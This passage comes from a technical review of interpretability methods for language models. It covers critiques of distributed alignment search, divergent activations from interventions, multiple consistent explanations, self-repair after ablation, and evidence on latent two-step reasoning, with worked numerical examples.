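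However, this result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it. They write that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but in this example it removes the loss. With $r = (0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, the change in the output is

$$\big((4, 0, 4) \cdot r\big)\big(r \cdot (0, 2, 1)\big) = \tfrac{4}{\sqrt 5} \cdot \sqrt 5 = 4$$

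and the output is 5 again. The misleading direction has the same row-space part apart from its length, so it passes the rescaled test as well. A network with a single output is too simple for this test to separate good directions from bad ones.

Wu and colleagues' more general point still holds. Training does not keep genuine representations out of the null space, so a large null-space component does not prove that a direction is misleading.

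They also argue that the copying network has more than one correct description. If we rotate its first two units by 45 degrees, their values become $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$, each with an output weight of $\sqrt{2}$. The network then computes $x - x + x$. In this description, patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ replaces the first term and gives $x' - x + x = x'$, so the patch reveals a real path whose effect another path normally cancels.

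Makelov and colleagues accept this for the copying network, and agree that the MLP in GPT-2 could in principle contain two paths that cancel. They think this is unlikely, because strong contributions that cancel almost exactly are probably rare. The result with random weights also suggests that these directions exist regardless of what the MLP has learned.

Wu and colleagues were also unconvinced by the experimental evidence. They read the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the examples right. A large relative reduction in logit difference can also be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the prediction barely changes. However, GPT-2's average logit difference is about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to roughly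 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one block.

Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and not tested on others, so DAS could have found a direction for the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer". In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, a later version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say their results suggest that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, co-wrote both this version and the reply.

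The two sides agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The remaining question is whether the MLP contains a dormant path or two paths that cancel. If two paths cancel, they should fail to cancel on some ordinary text, and the model's answer should then shift as it does under the patch. If the path is dormant, no ordinary text should move the activation far along the dormant direction. Neither paper reports a search for such text. No such input exists for the copying network, so the disagreement there is only about how to describe the network.

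For GPT-2, the result with random weights favours Makelov and colleagues. Even if they are wrong about the dormant path, the MLP patch does not show which path normally determines the answer.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

The formal definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the rotations that DAS uses, and researchers could use any reversible transformation, or alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that this freedom makes the test empty. For any algorithm and any network, there is an alignment map with which every interchange intervention gives the answer that the algorithm predicts, under five assumptions:

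1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. The paper shows that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second one if they compute with unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

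Such a map could work as follows on MoNLI. Suppose BERT uses the lookup route and never computes the relation between the nouns. The map could translate each activation into two coordinates, the relation and a serial number that identifies the input. Swapping in a different relation creates a pair of coordinates that no real input has. The map can translate this pair back into any activation, including one that leads BERT to the label INFER predicts. IIA would then be 100%, even though the map, not BERT, implements INFER.

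Researchers can find such maps by training instead of constructing them by hand. The paper used reversible neural networks as maps and applied them to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was again to identify the indirect object, and the hypothesised algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. These models don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases that the theorem covers.

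Pythia-410M began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer map, IIA was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including those before that point. With a rotation, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

The problem appeared in tests on names that were not in the training set, where the flexible maps had a low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

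Restricting the maps to rotations rules out the construction with serial numbers. A rotation treats every activation the same way, so it can't send each unusual combination to a convenient place. But this restriction makes sense only if the model stores its variables in linear subspaces. If BERT stored the lexical relation non-linearly, a rotation could miss it, and we could wrongly conclude from the low IIA that BERT doesn't use the relation. A more flexible map might find it, but might also find variables that don't exist. The paper calls this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers faced the same trade-off when they argued over strong and weak probes, and nobody found a principled way to settle how complex a probe should be.

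Linear maps can also give misleading results. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that the IIA of rotations sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the rotations had learned part of the task. The misleading direction in the copying network is also linear.

The two-number model shows how a linear map can give an unused property control of the output. Suppose the model picks a plural verb whenever $u$ is above 0.5, and $u$ again matches the subject's number, $z$, on 90% of sentences. A linear map could describe the activation by the coordinates $z$ and $u - z$. Swapping the first coordinate and translating back changes the second number to

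$$u' = u_b + z_s - z_b$$

where $b$ marks the base and $s$ the source. Whenever the two sentences differ in $z$, the verb now matches the source's $z$. If they differ in half of the pairs, IIA for the hypothesis that $z$ determines the verb is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 90% = 95%. Swapping $z$ directly, without the map, gives 50%.

*Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps can join causally unrelated features into a "parasite" that imitates a hypothesised variable, and reports that some linear maps find such features in practice. More flexible maps, such as a rotation combined with a further linear map, increase the risk. In one case, the subject's gender could control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding a parasite doesn't prove that the real variable is missing, since the model might store it non-linearly. The paper therefore still recommends trying more expressive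 maps when simple ones fail, and using harder tasks with them.

### Activations the model never produces

In the copying network, the second unit is 0 on every input, and the misleading patch sets it to a nonzero value. The later part of the network then receives an activation that no input could have produced. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such activations divergent and argues that most kinds of intervention produce them.

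Even swapping a single coordinate between two natural activations can produce one outside the natural region. Suppose all natural activations of some class lie within a circle of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that some swaps leave the natural region unless its shape is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured divergence in three common methods: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximation, and Boundless DAS. In all three, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than samples of natural activations were from each other.

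Whether a divergence from ordinary activations is harmful depends on the claim the researcher wants to support. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a number that, in ordinary runs, is near 3 when a second variable is high and near 1 when it is low. A swap might combine the value 1 with a high second variable. The sign is still positive, so the output doesn't change. This divergence doesn't undermine the claim that the researcher has found the directions that affect the output. It might still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer, where the unusual combination could have effects that later layers cancel.

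Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The network adds the three outputs and chooses class A if the total is positive. Each class has two natural inputs. The experimenter adds the difference between the class averages to each class-B activation, which should turn it into a class-A activation.

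| Activation | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions succeed, but the first works entirely through the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who saw only the network's answers would count the first intervention as evidence about how the network recognises class A.

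Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. In the example, this reduces the total to 0, and they conclude that the original effect came from divergence. A weakness of this check is that an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. Here the nearest mixture is the average of the two natural class-A activations, and the network does not assign that average to class A either.

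Some side effects appear only in certain contexts. An extended version of the network adds a third class, C, and a context value that comes from another part of the input. After the first intervention, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. With natural activations, it never answers C when the value is below 1.25. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would think the intervention had no side effects. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing a range of them and reporting how far the altered activations diverge from natural ones.

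Their remedy is to train DAS to keep its altered activations close to natural ones. For each swap, the researcher finds ordinary inputs whose variables already have the values that the swap is meant to produce. The average of their activations, $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, becomes a target for the altered activation $\hat{h}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\mathrm{CL}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}} + \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$$

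The number ε sets how much closeness counts relative to getting the predicted answer. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

Grant and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial data with ten classes. They used a version of the target that applies only to the directions carrying the variables, and trained only on that target rather than on the predicted answers. Divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% with both kinds of training. Training on the target gave higher accuracy when they applied the learned directions to classes from a different region of the data. Across 30 runs, divergence in training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on these new classes.

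This is a good reason to measure divergence, but so far the benefit on new data has been shown only in small artificial networks. The target is also an average, so it can have the same weakness as the average in the three-unit example. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't rule out remaining hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

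An intervention can also mislead without causing divergence. In the two-number model, the linear map usually turns (0, 0) into (1, 1) or the reverse. Both are ordinary activations, so a check for divergence would find little wrong, even though the model never uses $z$.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even when an intervention avoids all these problems, its results may fit more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could search through very large numbers of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "(a and not b) or (b and not a)" always give the same output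 but use different intermediate values.

Méloux and colleagues searched a network for groups of units that could hold the variables of two candidate XOR algorithms. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR on their own, then interpreting the units as logical steps. These parts had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

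Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but the benefit levelled off after four functions.

These counts probably exaggerate the conflict between explanations. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network could hold a variable in both places, for instance when one layer passes it to the next. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added, so it allows far fewer swaps that could rule out a wrong algorithm than language tasks do.

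Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Wu and colleagues also expect that a sufficiently complex model will often have several correct abstractions, especially when the algorithms are simple. Most algorithms that researchers test on language models are very simple compared with the model.

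Any explanation that reliably predicts a model's answers, or lets someone control them, is good enough for those purposes, and Wu and colleagues defend DAS partly on these grounds. Showing which reasoning route the model uses also requires evidence against the alternatives. For the GPT-2 model that computed "(a and b) or c", finding a site for "a and b" supports that formula, but the case would be stronger if an equally thorough search for "a or c", the variable that the rival formula needs, found nothing.

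## Interventions that miss a property the model uses

An intervention can leave the output unchanged even though the model uses the property. This can happen when the intervention erases the property incompletely and later layers use what remains. It can also happen when the intervention removes every trace of the property from the site it targets, because the rest of the model may hold the same information or compensate for the loss.

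### Two copies of one signal

Suppose two attention heads each output 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular, and the model's output is the larger of the two:

$$y = \max(s_1, s_2)$$

The table shows what happens when an experimenter ablates the heads in a sentence with a plural subject.

| Intervention | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
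| Set the first head to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set the second head to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both heads to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output depends only on the subject's number, but ablating either head alone changes nothing, so someone who tested one head at a time would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the number. The heads form an OR gate whose inputs always agree. Patching in the other direction would reveal both heads, because copying a 1 into either head in a sentence with a singular subject changes the output to 1. But if the model had three copies of the number and went with the majority, changing one copy would have no effect in either direction.

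Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two causes that are each sufficient to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that research on model internals inherits a problem with such effects from the counterfactual theory of causation, on which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. An overdetermined effect still happens when only one of its causes is removed, so this test misses both.

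Counterfactual dependence is also not always transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can affect an intermediate variable that affects the output, even though changing the component does not change the output.

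This matters for reasoning routes because they consist of intermediate variables. An earlier study of Pythia-70M found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but the search kept only components that affected the output and found nothing feeding into this feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature instead of the output, and found upstream features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

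Interventions based on a probe can also miss a property that the model encodes more than once. A standard probe can be accurate while using only one copy of the property, and an edit based on that probe leaves the other copies intact. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) addressed this by training probes with dropout, which randomly hides parts of the activation so that the probe can't depend on a single copy. Interventions based on these probes showed that question-answering models used syntax, which interventions based on standard probes had not shown.

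### Compensation after ablation

In the example with two heads, the second head does the same thing whether or not the first is working. In real models, other components often change what they do after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each attention layer's direct effect, which is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top-scoring next token. They also replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far that score fell.

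For most prompts and layers, the preferred token's score fell by less than the ablated layer's direct effect, even though the ablation also deprived later layers of information. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more than usual. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred token's score also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the size of the response.

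Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the part of the expected loss that does not appear:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

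Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Before computing its output scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to a smaller value $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

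Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, although no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as a rough guide.

A second mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. This small drop correctly measures how much the output depends on the head, but not how much information the head provides.

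Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the strength λ of the signal in those neurons, from normal (λ = 1) to fully reversed (λ = −1), and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$:

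$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 components tested, 52 had a reliably negative slope $\gamma_r$. As the signal weakened, their contributions shifted towards supporting the verdict in a roughly straight line, which suggests that these components respond to the signal all the time. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after serious damage would stay flat at first and then rise. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. However, two tasks are a narrow basis for a claim about all self-repair, and in the four larger models the researchers chose components whose outputs raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "false".

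Components oppose each other to some extent throughout ordinary text. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. The correction weakens when the earlier contribution does, so after an ablation the weaker correction would look like compensation. This can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern.

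It is less clear why models have true backups. Wang and colleagues, who found backup heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, suspected that dropout during training was the cause, but the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would make backups useful. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job and that the first head to do it signals that the job is done. GPT-2's backup heads do copy names on other text, as this account predicts, but heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups.

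These causes can operate together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Backups supplied 0.51 of this, and the rest came from rescaling and from other heads that stopped suppressing the answer.

### A property spread over many positions

A model can also store a property across many tokens, so that no single token matters much. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct represents a task it infers from examples. Each prompt gave five worked examples, such as "cat" followed by "CAT", and then a new word. The eight tasks included writing a word in capitals, repeating it and giving its antonym.

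A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy from the activation at the last token of the examples. The researchers then replaced that activation with the average activation from prompts for another task, but this did not make the model perform the other task in any of the 28 layers. When they replaced the activation with zeros in layer 14, the model still got every answer right. By the usual reasoning, these results would mean that the task can be decoded from the activation but the model does not use that information.

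When the researchers instead replaced the activations of all the example tokens in layer 8, the model switched from repeating words to writing them in capitals in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the example answers worked in 94% of trials, and replacing only the example inputs never worked. The success rate rose abruptly with the number of positions patched. Patching one to three had no effect, while patching ten worked 10% of the time and patching all of them 90%.

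A threshold like this can arise if later layers average ten copies of a property, each 0 or 1, and the answer changes when the average exceeds 0.5. If every copy starts at 0, patching one raises the average to 0.1 but leaves the answer the same until six copies are patched. A researcher who only counts changed answers would therefore miss the effect of the first five patches, even though each one moves the average by a tenth of the full effect. Cheng and Zhang classified only the model's answers, so their 0% doesn't rule out small shifts in its output scores.

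Joint patching also had limited success. Across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, patching the example answers changed the task in only 16.7% of trials on average. Seven pairs reached 50%, and 40 stayed below 10%. Patching from capitals without a full stop to capitals with one never worked, even though both tasks use the same operation. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the patched activations carry a template for the output's format rather than an abstract task. Their experiment therefore shows that the model uses information spread over the examples, but not that it uses the task identity the probe was trained to predict.

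A null result at one site supports only the claim that the output does not depend on the copy of the property there while the rest of the model stays intact. It rules out more at some sites than at others. BERT predicts a masked word from that word's final activation alone, so when Elazar and colleagues erased a property there, no other token could supply a copy and no later layer could compensate. When the intervention is at an early layer or a single token in a long prompt, the property can still reach the output by many other routes.

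### Interactions between sites

Some effects appear only when two sites change in ways that an ordinary run would not combine. Suppose component A feeds component B, their outputs are the numbers $a$ and $b$, and both are 0 on the clean prompt. If an experimenter changes $a$ and lets the model continue, B recomputes its own output and gets $b = a$. Consider two hypotheses about how the model's output depends on these numbers:

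$$f_1 = a + b, \qquad f_2 = a + b + a(b - a)$$

The additional term is zero whenever $a = 0$ or $b = a$, and every single-site patch meets one of these conditions.

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $b$ to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set $a$ to 1 and let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No number of single-site patches can tell the two hypotheses apart, but one joint patch can. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how much single-site patches leave undetermined. A cubic polynomial in $a$ and $b$ has ten coefficients. If B's output is a linear function of A's, possibly plus a constant, single-site patches reach only two lines that cross at the clean state. A cubic has four coefficients along each line, and the two lines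 share one value where they cross, so the patches can determine only 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of the ten, leaving 30% undetermined. With five sites, a cubic has 56 coefficients and single-site patches determine 16, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

These shares apply to idealised connections. If the connection between A and B is a softmax, the function that attention heads use to compute their weights, single-site patching cannot completely miss any polynomial interaction. Kadu and colleagues also recorded the states that patching reached in 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with each site reduced to one number. Single-site patching had some sensitivity to every cubic interaction in every run, but it was often a weak test. In 171 runs, the interaction that the connection predicts would have had a mean square more than ten times as large under joint patching. This comparison measures what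 an experiment could detect, not whether the models contain such interactions.

To test for one directly, Kadu and colleagues asked whether the effect of a name-mover head in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit changes when an S-inhibition head, which normally steers it, changes too. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference with the S-inhibition head's output set to $u$ and the name mover's set to $v$, and let 0 stand for each head's clean output. The change in the name mover's effect is

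$$T = \big[Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0)\big] - \big[Y(0, v) - Y(0, 0)\big]$$

In the invented example, with $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, this is 0 for $f_1$ and 2 for $f_2$. In GPT-2, the typical size of $T$ in the median run was 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest value in each run had a median of 17.4% across runs. The name mover's effect therefore carries over well. But the experiment forced the name mover's output, so it did not test whether S-inhibition heads change what the name mover writes, which is their main role in the circuit.

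Other interactions in the same circuit are large. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched each head in both directions, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Restoring one name mover in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered it by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. Restoring the heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect, but corrupting them had a clear effect. These results are compatible with the 2.62% because they compare one head with everything else in the model rather than with one other head.

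### Making a null result informative

Patching in both directions is a first step that takes little compute, but it can still miss backups. Researchers have to remove several components together to find those. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of removing a component when the rest of the model is intact, and again after removing a chosen set of other components. A backup is a component whose removal has a larger effect the second time. In the example with two identical signals, removing the second head changes the output by 0 while the first head works, and by 1 once the first is gone.

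Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2's name-mover heads. Removing the three main ones lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The method ranked known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. They also prove that no score for individual components of the intact model can always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

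Large joint ablations can damage a model in general, so they need a control. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and these removals did not reveal the backups (AUROC 0.40). Choosing the first set to remove is a harder problem. When every copy looks unimportant by itself, researchers have no indication of where to start, and trying all combinations soon takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

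A null result should also be reported with the smallest effect that the test could have detected, which depends partly on sample size. If a patch changes none of 10 answers, the 95% interval for the true rate extends to 28% by Cheng and Zhang's method. With 50 answers, it extends to 7%. Measuring the logit difference can reveal smaller effects, but numerical noise also limits what it can detect. Kadu and colleagues estimated this noise by rerunning the same patches in different batches. They had planned to compare the S-inhibition heads with early heads that have no known role in the task, but only 111 of the 268 runs with the early heads gave results more than ten times the noise. They reported the comparison as unresolved instead of claiming that the early heads don't interact with the name movers.

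When an intervention at one site has no detectable effect, the most useful comparison is often a joint intervention on the same property at several sites. Suppose erasing subject number at one site changes the logit difference by less than 0.1, the smallest effect the test can detect, while erasing it at every site changes the logit difference by 3. The model then uses subject number, and the first result shows only that the model does not depend on that one site. If erasing subject number everywhere also has no detectable effect, and new probes confirm that the erasure worked, the case that the model does not use the property on these inputs is much stronger.

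## Are intermediate reasoning steps used? Evidence from three settings

A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may first work out that the state is Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it may have learned a shortcut that links Dallas directly to Austin, since the two names often appear together. Texas is the bridge entity, the result of the first step and the starting point of the second. Only the stepwise route requires an internal representation of Texas.

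The same question arises for models that write out their reasoning before answering and for models trained to reason in activations instead of words. Researchers have found readable intermediate steps in all three settings, but interventions show that the answer depends on some steps far more than on others.

### Two-step questions without shortcuts

A careful choice of questions can rule out some shortcuts before anyone looks at the activations. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give an example in which a model must name the host of the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year by completing a sentence that ends in "the country of". A model could answer "United States" because that name often appears near Johansson's, or because it is a common way to continue "the country of". They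 blocked the first shortcut by keeping only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They blocked the second by discarding a correct answer if the model also gave it when the question named no particular person.

They then took the questions for which a model knew both separate facts and counted how often it answered the combined question without writing down the bridge entity. The table shows the two best models of the 41 they tested in 2024.

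| Model | Bridge is a country (%) | Bridge is a year (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 5.7 | 7.6 |

The overall figures are low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge. Only 166 have a country as the bridge, so the high scores come from a small set of questions. GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall when it could write out its reasoning, so it could combine these facts, but it rarely did so without writing out the steps. On a version of the test without the precautions, average scores were about three times as high, which suggests that much of the apparent two-step reasoning in less careful tests comes from shortcuts.

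Even a high score on the careful test doesn't show that a model computed the bridge entity. For example, some questions ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. A university that never appears in the same document as the anthem may resemble others in the same country that do, and the model could reuse their association with the anthem. Testing on unseen nouns in MoNLI had the same limitation. Ruling out this shortcut requires evidence from the activations.

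### Reading the bridge entity

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the bridge entity in six Llama and Pythia models. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They used Patchscopes, which uses the language model itself as the probe. They copied an activation from the question onto a placeholder at the end of a second prompt, which lists several names with short descriptions. If the activation at "Imagine" represents Lennon, the model should continue by naming and describing him.

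They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong even though it knew each fact separately. The table shows how often they could decode the bridge entity from the end of the first step ("Imagine") and the answer from the last token of the question.

| Model | Bridge, model right (%) | Bridge, model wrong (%) | Answer, model right (%) | Answer, model wrong (%) |
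|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49 | 48 | 71 | 33 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63 | 57 | 86 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75 | 78 | 80 | 65 |

In these models, the bridge entity was about as easy to decode when the model failed as when it succeeded. The gap was larger in two of the other models, for example 56% against 41% in LLaMA 2 7B. A decodable bridge entity is therefore a poor sign that the model will use it.

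The order of events fits the stepwise route. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became decodable around layer 8 on average, and the answer around layer 17. But a model might retrieve the performer of any song it reads about and still find the answer in another way. The method is also lenient. Biran and colleagues copied the activation from every layer into every layer of the second prompt, generated three continuations each time, and counted a success if any of them worked. In a 32-layer model, that is about 3,000 attempts per question.

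Yang and colleagues used the same method on Mistral 7B and found the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Models also answer questions better when the bridge entity is a country. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) conclude from this work that models bypass the bridge entity "entirely" on questions prone to shortcuts. Yang's experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, because it compared countries with years rather than shortcut-prone questions with shortcut-free ones.

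### Changing the bridge entity

Biran and colleagues suspected that some failures happen because the model finds the bridge entity too late, when few layers remain to look up the second fact. They tested this with back-patching. They saved one token's activation at a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the saved activation at an earlier layer, which left more layers for the second lookup. Back-patching at the end of the first step corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model, with the lowest rate in LLaMA 2 13B and the highest in Pythia 6.9B.

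These figures count a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The percentages are therefore an upper limit on what a fixed choice of layers would achieve, and some corrections could be chance effects of disturbing the model. The experiment supports the idea that depth limits silent reasoning. It is weaker evidence about how models reach their correct answers, because in an ordinary run no layer receives an activation from a later one.

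Replacing the bridge entity is a more direct test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence about Dallas. They trained a replacement model, which approximates the MLP blocks with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then traced which features influenced the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

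To check this account in Claude itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same sentence written about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the features for Dallas made it name other state capitals, while suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give completions that were not capitals. The model therefore seems to combine separate information about the place and the kind of answer.

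The swap alone does not rule out the possibility that the California features also carry the name "Sacramento", in which case inserting them would produce the same answer without a second step. Inserting them into a question about the state's largest city would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that reasons stepwise should answer "Los Angeles". Lindsey and colleagues also present their examples as selected successes, since their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

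### Two routes in one model

A model can use both routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut in the Dallas example. Pan and colleagues review research in which small transformers trained from scratch first memorised answers to two-step questions. A circuit that combines the facts then gradually replaced the memorising one, so both would have been active for a time.

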